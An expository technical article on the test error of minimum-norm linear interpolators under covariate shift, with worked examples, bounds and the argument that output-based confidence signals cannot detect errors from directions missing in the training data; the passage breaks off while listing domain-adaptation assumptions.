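# Test error of overparameterised linear models under covariate shift, and what model outputs miss outside the training data

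## Linear regression with more parameters than data, and covariate shift

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of input values by multiplying each value by a parameter and adding the products. In the textbook case, there are far more examples than parameters, and one parameter vector fits the data best. An overparameterised model, such as many neural networks, has more parameters than training examples and can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. These exact fits agree on the training inputs but can disagree by any amount on other inputs, so the error there depends on which fit the training algorithm finds and on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

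Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the relation between input and response stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs may be used on blurred ones. Its owner often has plenty of the new photographs but no labels for them, and would like to know how far accuracy has dropped. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, argued that most methods for estimating this drop use only the model's outputs, and so miss errors that come from directions absent from the training data. They made the argument in an overparameterised linear model, where the relevant quantities have exact formulas.

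### Why many parameter vectors fit

The training data consist of n inputs, each a list of d numbers, with d larger than n. The inputs form the rows of an n-by-d data matrix X, and the n responses form a vector y. A model with parameter vector θ predicts Xθ. We assume for now that the responses contain no noise and come from a ground-truth predictor θ*, so y = Xθ*.

Fitting the data exactly means solving Xθ = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. If θ is a solution and Xv = 0, then θ + v is also a solution. The vectors v with Xv = 0 are those orthogonal to every training input, and they form a subspace of dimension at least d − n.

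The complement of that subspace is the training span, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. It has n dimensions if no training input is a linear combination of the others, which the formulas below assume. Every parameter vector splits in exactly one way into a part inside the training span and a part orthogonal to it, the off-span component. The responses y depend only on the part of θ* inside the training span. Two ground truths that differ only in their off-span components therefore produce identical training sets, and no algorithm can use the data to distinguish them.

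### Which one gradient descent finds

Gradient descent on the squared error starts somewhere, here at θ = 0, and repeats the step

θ ← θ + t Xᵀ(y − Xθ),

where t is the step size. Whatever the residual y − Xθ is, multiplying it by Xᵀ gives a linear combination of the training inputs. Each step therefore stays inside the training span. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this to prove where the process ends. With t at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the steps converge to a solution of the least-squares problem, and that solution must also lie in the span.

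Only one exact fit, θ̂, lies in the span of the training inputs. If there were two, their difference would be both in the span and orthogonal to it, so it would be zero. θ̂ is also the shortest exact fit, because any other is θ̂ + v with v orthogonal to θ̂, and ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. This is why θ̂ is called the minimum-norm interpolator, where "interpolator" means exact fit. *Fit without fear* (2021) makes the same geometric argument and extends it to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step.

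The formula follows in two lines. Since θ̂ lies in the span, θ̂ = Xᵀa for some vector a of n numbers. Putting this into Xθ̂ = y gives XXᵀa = y, so

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

With noiseless labels, y = Xθ*, and this becomes

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ* = Pθ*.

The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X is the orthogonal projection onto the training span, so it leaves vectors in the span unchanged and maps vectors orthogonal to the span to zero. Without label noise, training therefore recovers the component of θ* in the span exactly and sets the orthogonal component to zero. If the labels contain noise ε, the solution gains a term Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, which also lies in the span. Under special conditions this term adds little test error, which is called benign overfitting.

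The fit has no component off the span because the starting point has none. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the exact fit nearest to its starting point. From a start θ₀, that fit is θ₀ + P(θ* − θ₀), so training does not change the off-span component of θ₀.

The solution also depends on the optimiser. According to *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017), almost all methods that build their steps from plain gradients, including momentum and conjugate gradients, converge to the minimum-norm solution. Adaptive methods such as Adam and AdaGrad rescale each coordinate by its past gradients and can converge to a different one. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which the first feature of every input equals its label (+1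 or −1), the next two are always 1, and every other feature is useless on new data. When most examples are positive, AdaGrad gives the first three features the same positive weight τ. A new example with label y then scores τ(y + 2), which is positive for either label, so AdaGrad classifies every new example as positive. The minimum-norm solution makes no errors on the same problem.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) analyses sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. It shows that, with one training input, this method finds the solution whose largest entry in absolute value is as small as possible. For the input (2, 1) with response 5, that solution is (5/3, 5/3), while the minimum-norm solution is (2, 1). The first is not a multiple of the input, so it lies outside the training span. It still contains no information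 about the part of θ* outside the span, because the response contained none.

### An example in three dimensions

Let the two training inputs be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and let θ* = (3, 0, 0). The responses are then 3 and 0. The matrices are small enough to do by hand:

```
X = [ 1  1  0 ]     XXᵀ = [ 2  1 ]     (XXᵀ)⁻¹ = 1/3 [  2  -1 ]
    [ 0  1  1 ]           [ 1  2 ]                   [ -1   2 ]

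P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X = 1/3 [  2   1  -1 ]
                     [  1   2   1 ]
                     [ -1   1   2 ]
```

Multiplying P by θ* gives θ̂ = (2, 1, −1). The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the same result, because (XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (2, −1) and twice the first input minus the second is (2, 1, −1). On the training inputs, θ̂ predicts 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 − 1 = 0, matching the training labels.

The direction orthogonal to both inputs is (1, −1, 1), so the exact fits are the vectors (2, 1, −1) + c(1, −1, 1), with squared length 6 + 3c². Gradient descent from zero converges to θ̂, the fit with c = 0. The true vector is (3, 0, 0), which has c = 1 and squared length 9. It looks simpler than θ̂ because it has only one non-zero entry, but it is longer, and the two training examples don't favour it over the other exact fits. With step size 1/3, the first two steps of gradient descent reach (1, 1, 0) and (4/3, 1, −1/3),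 both orthogonal to (1, −1, 1). Later steps approach θ̂ and remain orthogonal to that direction.

### Covariate shift, test loss and excess risk

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the input density p(x) while the label probabilities p(y|x) stay constant, and gives changes in contrast and brightness as examples. In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same.

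The rows of the matrix X̃ are m test inputs, with true responses ỹ. The test span and its projection P̃ are defined from X̃ in the same way as the training span and P are from X. Yu and colleagues express covariate shift by assuming that a single θ* satisfies both Xθ* = y and X̃θ* = ỹ. If the n + m training and test inputs are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n + m, such a θ* exists for any labels, even random ones. Any useful conclusion about shift must therefore also depend on something else, such as the length and direction of θ*.

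The test loss is the mean squared error on the m test inputs, (1/m)‖X̃θ̂ − ỹ‖². Results about noisy labels usually concern the excess risk instead. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, define it as the expected squared error on a new draw from the test distribution, minus the error that the best predictor for that distribution would make anyway. When training and test share θ*, the noise cancels and the excess risk of θ̂ is

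(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test inputs (taken to have mean zero). Mallinar and colleagues also allow the best predictor to change between training and test, which adds a term for the distance between the two predictors. Under pure covariate shift that term is zero.

### Logits and confidence

A classifier with k classes produces k raw scores for each input, z₁ to z_k, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

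pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)).

A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is about 67%. Doubling all three logits raises it to about 87% without changing the predicted class. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can therefore change a classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

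For this reason, a softmax output is not necessarily the probability that the prediction is correct. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, and notes that networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) cites a 2005 finding that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, and reports that the larger networks of 2017 no longer were. A common fix is to divide all logits by a single constant before the softmax.

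In the linear model, the vector of test outputs X̃θ̂ takes the place of the logits. An output-based signal is any estimate of error or unfamiliarity computed from a model's outputs alone, such as the average confidence or average entropy (how evenly the softmax spreads its probability) over a test set.

### Why study linear models

Neural networks are not linear, but Hastie and colleagues argue that linear regression is relevant to them because training barely moves the parameters of some very large networks from their random starting values. The output is then approximately linear in the small change of the parameters, and training amounts to linear regression in which each input is replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Here d is the number of network parameters, which is easily larger than n. Experiments on such linearised networks are one way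 to test the theory.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens in a nearly linear regime, but it also stresses that linearised networks do not learn new internal features. The linear approximation therefore often overestimates how much data a real network needs for a task. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own model, whose features are fixed in advance. A theorem about linear regression can suggest why a network fails under shift, but experiments are needed to test whether the network fails for that reason.

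### Three meanings of "training data manifold"

Yu and colleagues say that output-based methods cannot detect information "orthogonal to the training manifold". The phrase is common in machine learning and can mean at least three things.

In their linear model it means the training span, as defined above. An input is off the span if it has any component, however small, orthogonal to all the training inputs. The input's size and plausibility don't matter. In the three-dimensional example, the input (1000, 1000, 0) is on the span, though it looks nothing like the training data.

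A looser meaning is the major directions, the few in which the training inputs vary a lot, without the many minor directions in which they vary little. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that the data lie exactly in a low-dimensional linear subspace and call the directions orthogonal to it "off-manifold". To support the assumption, they measured how much of the variance in two image collections a few directions capture. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153 of 784. These results support only the looser meaning. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for their exact span to fill the whole space of pixel values, and the last 5% of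 the variance lies in directions outside the 216. An exact span that leaves directions out becomes realistic when d exceeds n, as with the gradient inputs of a linearised network.

The third meaning is the mathematical one, a curved surface. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a manifold as a smooth object that looks flat close up, so a few coordinates suffice near any point even if the surrounding space has thousands of dimensions. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near such an object. For example, most random arrays of pixels look like noise, and images of faces occupy a thin subset of all possible images. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning often abuses the term, and that a dataset's low-dimensional structure is not guaranteed to have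 the properties of a true manifold.

The linear theory concerns the first two meanings. A linear subspace is a flat manifold, but a curved manifold is not the same as the span of its points. For example, a circle around the origin is one-dimensional, but its points span the whole plane, including the circle's centre, which is not on the circle. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's examples include a family of k-dimensional surfaces in a space of 2k dimensions that no smaller linear subspace contains. Inputs can therefore be far from a curved data manifold and still have no off-span component.

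## What the test error depends on: an exact formula and simple bounds

Without label noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is θ̂ = Pθ*, and its error on any test set has a short exact formula, which Yu and colleagues give. The true test responses are X̃θ* and the predictions are X̃Pθ*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

X̃θ̂ − ỹ = X̃Pθ* − X̃θ* = −X̃(I − P)θ*,

so

TestLoss = (1/m)‖X̃(I − P)θ*‖².

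This holds for any test set, however small, and for inputs from any distribution.

For a single test input x, the size of the error is |xᵀ(I − P)θ*|. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so xᵀ(I − P)θ* is also the dot product of (I − P)x and (I − P)θ*, the off-span components of the test input and the ground truth. The model makes an error at x only if both components are non-zero and they are not orthogonal.

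### Error needs both components

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the training inputs were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the fit was θ̂ = (2, 1, −1), and the only off-span direction was (1, −1, 1). The ground truth could be (3, 0, 0), which has off-span component (1, −1, 1), or (2, 1, −1), which has none. Both give the training responses 3 and 0, so they lead to the same fit. The test input (1, 2, 1) is the sum of the training inputs and so lies in their span, while (1, 0, 0) has off-span component (1/3, −1/3, 1/3).

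| Test input | Ground truth | Which has an off-span component | True response | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | neither | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | ground truth only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −1) | test input only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With more than one off-span direction, the error can be zero even when the test input and the ground truth both have off-span components. Suppose the training inputs span only the first two of four coordinates. A test input that adds the third coordinate causes no error if the ground truth's off-span component lies entirely in the fourth.

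*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) derives the same projection and concludes that the fit "cannot perfectly generalize" if the ground truth has a non-zero off-span component. That is true over all possible inputs, but the error on a particular test set can still be zero, as in the second row of the table. In their slides, Yu and colleagues note that the loss is zero when the training and test spans coincide, though it is enough for the test span to lie inside the training span.

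The loss depends on P̃(I − P)θ*, the part of the off-span component of θ* that lies in the test span. Yu and colleagues describe this part as "in the span of X̃ but not X", which could be misread as the part of θ* itself that lies in the test span. The two differ when, for example, the test input is (0, 1, 0) and the ground truth θ* is (3, 0, 0). These vectors are orthogonal, so θ* has no component in the test span and the true response is 0. But the shortest exact fit gives the second coordinate a weight of 1, so the model predicts 1 and P̃(I − P)θ* is not zero.

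### Starting from a pretrained model

If gradient descent starts from a non-zero θ₀, it ends at θ₀ + P(θ* − θ₀), and the same subtraction gives a test loss of (1/m)‖X̃(I − P)(θ* − θ₀)‖². Pretraining can therefore reduce error in directions that the later training data lack, if it brings θ₀ close to θ* in those directions.

With more than one layer, further training can undo some of this benefit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts vᵀBx, where B is a pretrained feature extractor and v is a final layer, or head. Gradient descent leaves the features Bu unchanged for any direction u orthogonal to the training inputs, but it changes v and the features in the training directions to fit each other. The new head can then be wrong for the unchanged features Bu.

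They also compared the two approaches on ten image datasets with distribution shift. Fine-tuning all layers averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data and 59% on shifted data, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. The linear analysis offers one explanation for this pattern.

### Principal angles

The exact formula requires θ*, which is unknown in practice. A bound can replace some of the information about θ* with a measure of how far the test span departs from the training span. Principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension, provide such a measure.

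The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, gives an equivalent definition. The two subspaces have orthonormal bases e₁, e₂, … and f₁, f₂, … such that eᵢ·fⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j, and eᵢ·fᵢ is the cosine of the i-th angle.

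The following four-dimensional example will also serve for the bounds:

```
training inputs:  (1, 0, 0, 0)   (0, 1, 0, 0)
test inputs:      (3, 0, 1, 0)   (0, 0, 0, 2)
```

The closest pair of directions is (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 3/√10, so the angle is about 18°. The remaining directions are (0, 0, 0, 1) in the test span and (0, 1, 0, 0) in the training span, which are at 90° to each other.

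The test error depends on φ, the largest angle between any vector in the test span and its projection onto the training span. If the test span has more dimensions than the training span, it contains a vector orthogonal to every training input, so φ is 90°. This can happen even when all the principal angles between the spans are small. For example, if the test span is a plane and the training span is a line in it, their only principal angle is 0°, but the plane also contains a direction at 90° to the line.

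### A bound from the largest angle

Let w = (I − P)θ*, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of X̃ᵀX̃/m, which is the largest mean square of the test inputs along any single direction. The derivation below is the author's own.

1. The test inputs have no component outside the test span, so X̃w = X̃P̃w. The loss is therefore at most λ‖P̃w‖².
2. Since w is orthogonal to the training span, P̃w = P̃(I − P)w. The length of this vector is at most ‖P̃(I − P)‖ ‖w‖, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.
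3. That factor is sin φ. A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so ‖P̃(I − P)‖ = ‖(I − P)P̃‖. For a unit vector v in the test span, ‖(I − P)v‖ is the sine of the angle between v and the training span, and the largest such value is sin φ.

Together these steps give

TestLoss ≤ λ sin²φ ‖(I − P)θ*‖².

*Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) states the identity in step 3 for subspaces of equal dimension and traces the largest principal angle to Camille Jordan's 1875 work.

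In the three-dimensional example with test input (1, 0, 0) and ground truth (3, 0, 0), λ is 1, sin²φ is 1/3 and ‖w‖² is 3. The bound and the loss are both 1. In general, the bound is exact if one test direction v has both the largest mean square and the largest angle, and w is parallel to (I − P)v.

### When the bound is loose

Suppose the ground truth in the four-dimensional example is (1, 1, 2, 1). The fit is (1, 1, 0, 0), which predicts 3 and 0 for the test inputs. The true responses are 5 and 2, so the loss is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The bound is 25, because λ is 5, sin²φ is 1 and ‖w‖² is 5.

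One reason for the gap is that test inputs may be largest in directions the training data already covers. If the first test input were (300, 0, 1, 0), λ would rise to about 45,000 and the bound to about 225,000, but the loss would still be 4 because the model handles the first coordinate correctly at any size. The bound is therefore likely to be very loose when training and test inputs share their major directions.

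The largest angle can also be unrepresentative of the others. Aubrun proves that the principal angles between two random subspaces, each with half the dimensions of the whole space, become evenly spread between 0° and 90° as the dimension grows. The largest value of sin² then approaches 1, although the average is 1/2. If each subspace has a tenth of the dimensions, nearly all the angles lie between 53° and 90° in the limit. The largest angle approaches 90° in both cases, so sin²φ gives almost no information about the overlap.

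The factor ‖w‖² can also be too large, because w is the whole off-span component of the ground truth, including any part orthogonal to all the test inputs. When there are far fewer test inputs than off-span directions (d − n), that part can be most of w.

Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training, shows how a loose bound of this kind can mislead. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, trained an overparameterised linear model on one dataset after another, with a single ground truth behind all of them. The algebra is the same as here: after training on the first dataset, the loss on the second is the test loss of this section, up to the factor 1/m. Once the model has trained on the second dataset too, the forgetting of the first is at most half the largest value of cos²θ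 sin²θ over the principal angles θ. (They scale the data matrices and the ground truth to have norm at most 1.)

This expression is greatest at 45° and zero at 0° and 90°. At 90°, training on the second dataset does not change predictions on the first, so nothing is forgotten. For the same reason, training on the first dataset does not help with the second, and the test loss before the second round of training is highest.

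*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) bounded forgetting by a product of similar factors: a largest singular value, a matrix of angles and a norm. It concluded that greater similarity between tasks raises the risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues, whose result disagrees, attribute the difference to the looseness of the earlier bound. A valid product bound can still mislead about how error changes with the angle.

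### The worst ground truth of a given length

A tighter bound keeps the directions and sizes of the test inputs together. Suppose we know only that ‖(I − P)θ*‖ is at most B. The loss is wᵀMw, where

M = (1/m)(I − P)X̃ᵀX̃(I − P).

Its maximum over all w of length at most B is B² times the largest eigenvalue of M, reached when w has length B and lies along the corresponding eigenvector. (This form of the derivation is the author's own.) The maximum cannot exceed the angle bound with ‖w‖ = B, since that bound holds for every such w. In the four-dimensional example, the non-zero eigenvalues of M are 1/2 and 2, so the maximum is 2B².

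With one test input, the worst squared error is B²‖(I − P)x‖². *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves a more general version for spaces of functions defined by a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. Among all functions of norm at most 1, the largest error that minimum-norm interpolation can make at x is the square root of

k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀKₙ⁻¹kₙ(x).

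Here kₙ(x) is the vector of similarities between x and the training inputs, and Kₙ is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs. The linear model has the kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, so kₙ(x) = Xx and Kₙ = XXᵀ. The expression becomes xᵀx − xᵀPx, which is ‖(I − P)x‖².

*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) gives a bound for whole test sets, also without assuming that the data are random. The mean squared error is at most the squared distance between the true function and the fitted one, times a geometric factor that depends on the two samples. The paper connects such results to a literature on "optimal recovery" that goes back to 1959.

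The inequality for one input also implies that an error of size e at x requires the ground truth to have an off-span component of length at least e/‖(I − P)x‖. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) applies this idea by adding a test input to the training set with various possible labels. A label that differs from the original prediction by e increases the squared length of the fit by e²/‖(I − P)x‖². In the three-dimensional example, the prediction for the input (1, 0, 0) is 2, and adding that input with the label 3 raises the squared length from 6 to 6 + 1/(1/3) = 9.

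When an input is close to the span, changing its label even slightly makes the fitted parameter vector much longer, so the paper concludes that the prediction can be trusted. Far from the span, many labels give fitted vectors of similar length, so length gives no clear reason to prefer one label. This reasoning assumes that the true parameter vector is short, which we cannot confirm from the training data.

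### The average over ground truths

The worst ground truth may be very untypical. An alternative is to average over an isotropic Gaussian prior, in which the d entries of θ* are independent, with mean zero and variance τ². The average of θ*θ*ᵀ is then τ²I, and the average test loss is

(1/m) tr(X̃(I − P) τ²I (I − P)X̃ᵀ) = (τ²/m) tr(X̃(I − P)X̃ᵀ).

The trace is the sum of the squared lengths of the test inputs' off-span components. The average loss is therefore τ² times their mean squared off-span length. (The derivation for a whole test set is the author's own.)

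The average-case loss above is also the posterior variance of the response in Bayesian linear regression, averaged over the test inputs. Under the isotropic prior, Pθ* and (I − P)θ* are independent, so noiseless training labels, which determine Pθ*, do not change the distribution of (I − P)θ*. The posterior of θ* therefore has mean θ̂ and covariance τ²(I − P), and the labels affect only the mean. The posterior variance of the response at x is τ²‖(I − P)x‖².

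A prior on the parameters is also a prior on functions. The University of Edinburgh's *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* explains that Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It calls this process degenerate because a limited number of function values determines the whole function. Here, d linearly independent training inputs make I − P zero, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere.

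The kernel determines whether distance from the training data affects the posterior variance. With one training input, the linear kernel gives zero posterior variance at every multiple of that input, however far away. Under the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), the variance at a distance γ from the training input is 1 − e⁻², or about 86% of its prior value. For many smooth kernels, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* bounds the posterior variance at x by a power of the size of the gaps between nearby training inputs.

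The average-case formula needs no test labels, but it needs a value for τ. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* warns that posterior intervals can be miscalibrated if the true function is not a draw from the assumed prior. It recommends choosing the kernel from the observed values, for example by maximum likelihood. For the linear model, maximum likelihood gives τ² = ‖θ̂‖²/n.

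In the four-dimensional example this estimate is 2/2 = 1, which gives an average loss of 2.5. The actual loss is 4 if the ground truth is (1, 1, 2, 1) and zero if it is (1, 1, 0, 0), although both produce the same training labels. The estimate assumes that the parameters are about as large in the unseen directions as in the seen ones.

### The values compared

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) describes the posterior variance as both an average-case and a worst-case error. For one noiseless test input, the two formulas agree if τ = B. With several test inputs, they generally differ because one ground truth usually cannot be the worst case for every input.

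A fair comparison should also give both cases the same typical off-span length. Under the prior, the expected squared length of (I − P)θ* is τ²(d − n). Setting τ² = B²/(d − n) makes this equal to B². The average loss is then B² times the mean eigenvalue of M over the d − n off-span directions, while the worst case is B² times the largest. The worst case can therefore be at most d − n times the average. (This comparison is the author's own.)

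The four-dimensional example has two off-span directions. With B² = 5 and τ² = 2.5, the values are:

| Quantity | What it requires besides the inputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss, θ* = (1, 1, 2, 1) | the off-span component (0, 0, 2, 1) | 4 |
| Exact loss, θ* = (1, 1, 1, 2) | the off-span component (0, 0, 1, 2) | 8.5 |
| Average case | the prior variance τ² | 6.25 |
| Worst case | the maximum length B | 10 |
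| Largest-angle bound | the maximum length B | 25 |

Both ground truths have an off-span component of squared length 5, and both produce the training responses 1 and 1. The loss more than doubles when the larger weight moves from the third coordinate to the fourth, where the test inputs are larger. The loss would be 10, the worst case, if the whole off-span component lay in the fourth coordinate, and 2.5 if it lay in the third.

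## Why a model's outputs do not register directions missing from training

The worst-case and average-case formulas use the inputs, but output-based signals such as average confidence do not. Yu and colleagues argue that the linear model's outputs do not depend on the components of the inputs and the ground truth that cause the error.

### The argument

Without label noise, the trained model is Pθ*, so its outputs on the test inputs are X̃Pθ*. For a single test input x, the output is the dot product of Px and Pθ*, the components of the input and the ground truth inside the training span. The error at x is, up to sign, the dot product of their components outside that span.

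The output and the error therefore depend on separate parts of x and θ*. Adding an off-span vector to a test input or to θ* can change the true response but does not change the prediction. Average confidence, average entropy and anything else computed from the outputs alone therefore stay the same.

In the three-dimensional example, the fit was (2, 1, −1). The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) differ only by an off-span vector, and the model outputs 2 for both. If the ground truth is (3, 0, 0), the true responses are 3 and 2, so the model is wrong only on the first input.

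A model's outputs can still give a useful warning if a shift changes the in-span and off-span components of the inputs together, because the outputs then change along with the error. To show a case where the outputs give no warning, Yu and colleagues constructed a shift that changes only the off-span components.

### A shift that leaves the outputs unchanged

Each input has 1,500 coordinates. In the 500 training inputs, the first 1,000 coordinates are independent standard Gaussians and the last 500 are zero. In the 500 test inputs, the first 1,000 coordinates have the same distribution, but the last 500 are Gaussians with standard deviation σ.

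The example is easiest to calculate as noiseless regression. Let θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the true response is the sum of the first and last coordinates. The training span lies within the first 1,000 coordinates. This means that Pe₁₅₀₀ = 0 and the fit is θ̂ = Pe₁. The error on a test input x then has two independent parts:

- The part x·(I − P)e₁ has variance ‖(I − P)e₁‖². The training span is a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space, so on average it captures half of the squared length of e₁. The other half, 0.5, is the average variance of this part.
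- The part x₁₅₀₀ has variance σ².

The expected test loss is therefore 0.5 + σ². The output x·Pe₁ has the same distribution for every σ, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖Pe₁‖², which is also about 0.5.

The loss is not zero at σ = 0 because 500 examples cannot span 1,000 dimensions. A labelled validation set from the training distribution would measure that part of the loss but not the σ² term, which comes from coordinates that are always zero in that distribution.

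The simulation that Yu and colleagues published is binary classification. The label is the sign of x₁ + x₁₅₀₀, and they fit a linear regression to the labels. In training x₁₅₀₀ is zero, so the label is just the sign of x₁. For a test input, the model's score and the sum x₁ + x₁₅₀₀ are jointly Gaussian with correlation

ρ = c/√(1 + σ²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between θ̂ and e₁, about 0.48 here. Two such variables have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which gives the error rates below. (The calculations for both versions are the author's own.)

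| σ | Expected test loss (regression) | Variance of the outputs (regression) | Error rate (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 47% |

As σ grows, the regression loss increases without limit, but the classification error levels off at 50% because the label comes to depend almost entirely on x₁₅₀₀, which the model does not use. In the published plot, the test error rises with σ while the confidence score stays flat. Linear Projection Norm, which also uses the test inputs, does vary with σ.

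The outputs stay the same only because the first 1,000 coordinates do. Suppose a preprocessing step rescales every input to the same length. A test input has a squared length of about 1,000 + 500σ², so rescaling would divide its first 1,000 coordinates by about √(1 + σ²/2). At σ = 2, the outputs would be about 42% smaller than at σ = 0, and average confidence would fall. Whether confidence tracks error under a real shift therefore depends on how the shift changes the in-span components.

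### The inputs reveal the new directions

Output-based signals fail in this example because they discard the inputs. Anyone who has both X and X̃ can compute the off-span component of every test input. Its mean squared length here is about 500 + 500σ², which increases with σ.

We can use this length and the average-case formula to estimate the loss. The maximum-likelihood value of the prior variance, ‖θ̂‖²/n, is about 0.5/500 = 0.001. Multiplying the formula by this value gives an estimated loss of 0.5 + 0.5σ², which is correct at σ = 0 but rises half as fast as the actual loss as σ increases.

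The training data do not determine how fast the loss rises with σ². If the ground truth were e₁ alone, the loss would stay at 0.5 for every σ, but if it were e₁ + 3e₁₅₀₀, the loss would be 0.5 + 9σ². The training responses, the outputs and the estimate would be the same in both cases.

### The ground truth along them is not identifiable

This limitation applies to every method that uses only X, y and X̃. The following proof is the author's own. It assumes that at least one test input x̃ has a non-zero off-span component r = (I − P)x̃, and it uses the parameter vectors θₜ = θ̂ + tr for t ≥ 0.

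1. Since r is orthogonal to every training input, Xθₜ = Xθ̂ = y. Any θₜ could therefore be the ground truth behind the same X, y and X̃.
2. If θₜ is the ground truth, the test loss is (t²/m)‖X̃r‖².
3. One entry of X̃r is x̃·r = ‖r‖², which is not zero. As t increases from zero, the loss therefore takes every non-negative value.

A method that uses only X, y and X̃ returns the same answer for every t, or the same distribution of answers if it is randomised. So it can neither identify the loss nor give a finite upper bound that always holds. This applies to average confidence, off-span lengths and the Projection Norm, because all three are functions of X, y and X̃.

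If ‖(I − P)θ*‖ is at most B, the loss is bounded and can take any value from zero to the worst case from the previous section. Estimating the loss as the midpoint of this range minimises the largest possible error, which is still half the width of the range.

Labels from the new directions also help. In the three-dimensional example, the possible ground truths are (2, 1, −1) + c(1, −1, 1), and the true response at (1, 0, 0) is 2 + c. One label at that input determines c, but more labels inside the training span would give no information about it, however many were added.

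*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a probabilistic version. Every training input is 0 and its label is a coin flip, while the label at input 1 is a hidden bit. A million examples at input 0 contain no information about the bit, but a single example at input 1 reveals it. In a noisy variant, a small fraction η of the training examples come from input 1, and the number of examples needed to learn the bit grows as 1/η. Young concludes that a single uncertainty score conflates the need for more data with the need for different data.

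### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means using labelled data from a source distribution and unlabelled data from a target distribution to predict the target's labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make it possible:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs are similar. The measure of similarity takes two classifiers from the chosen class and compares how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The distance between the distributions is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
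- Some classifier in the class has low error on both source and target.

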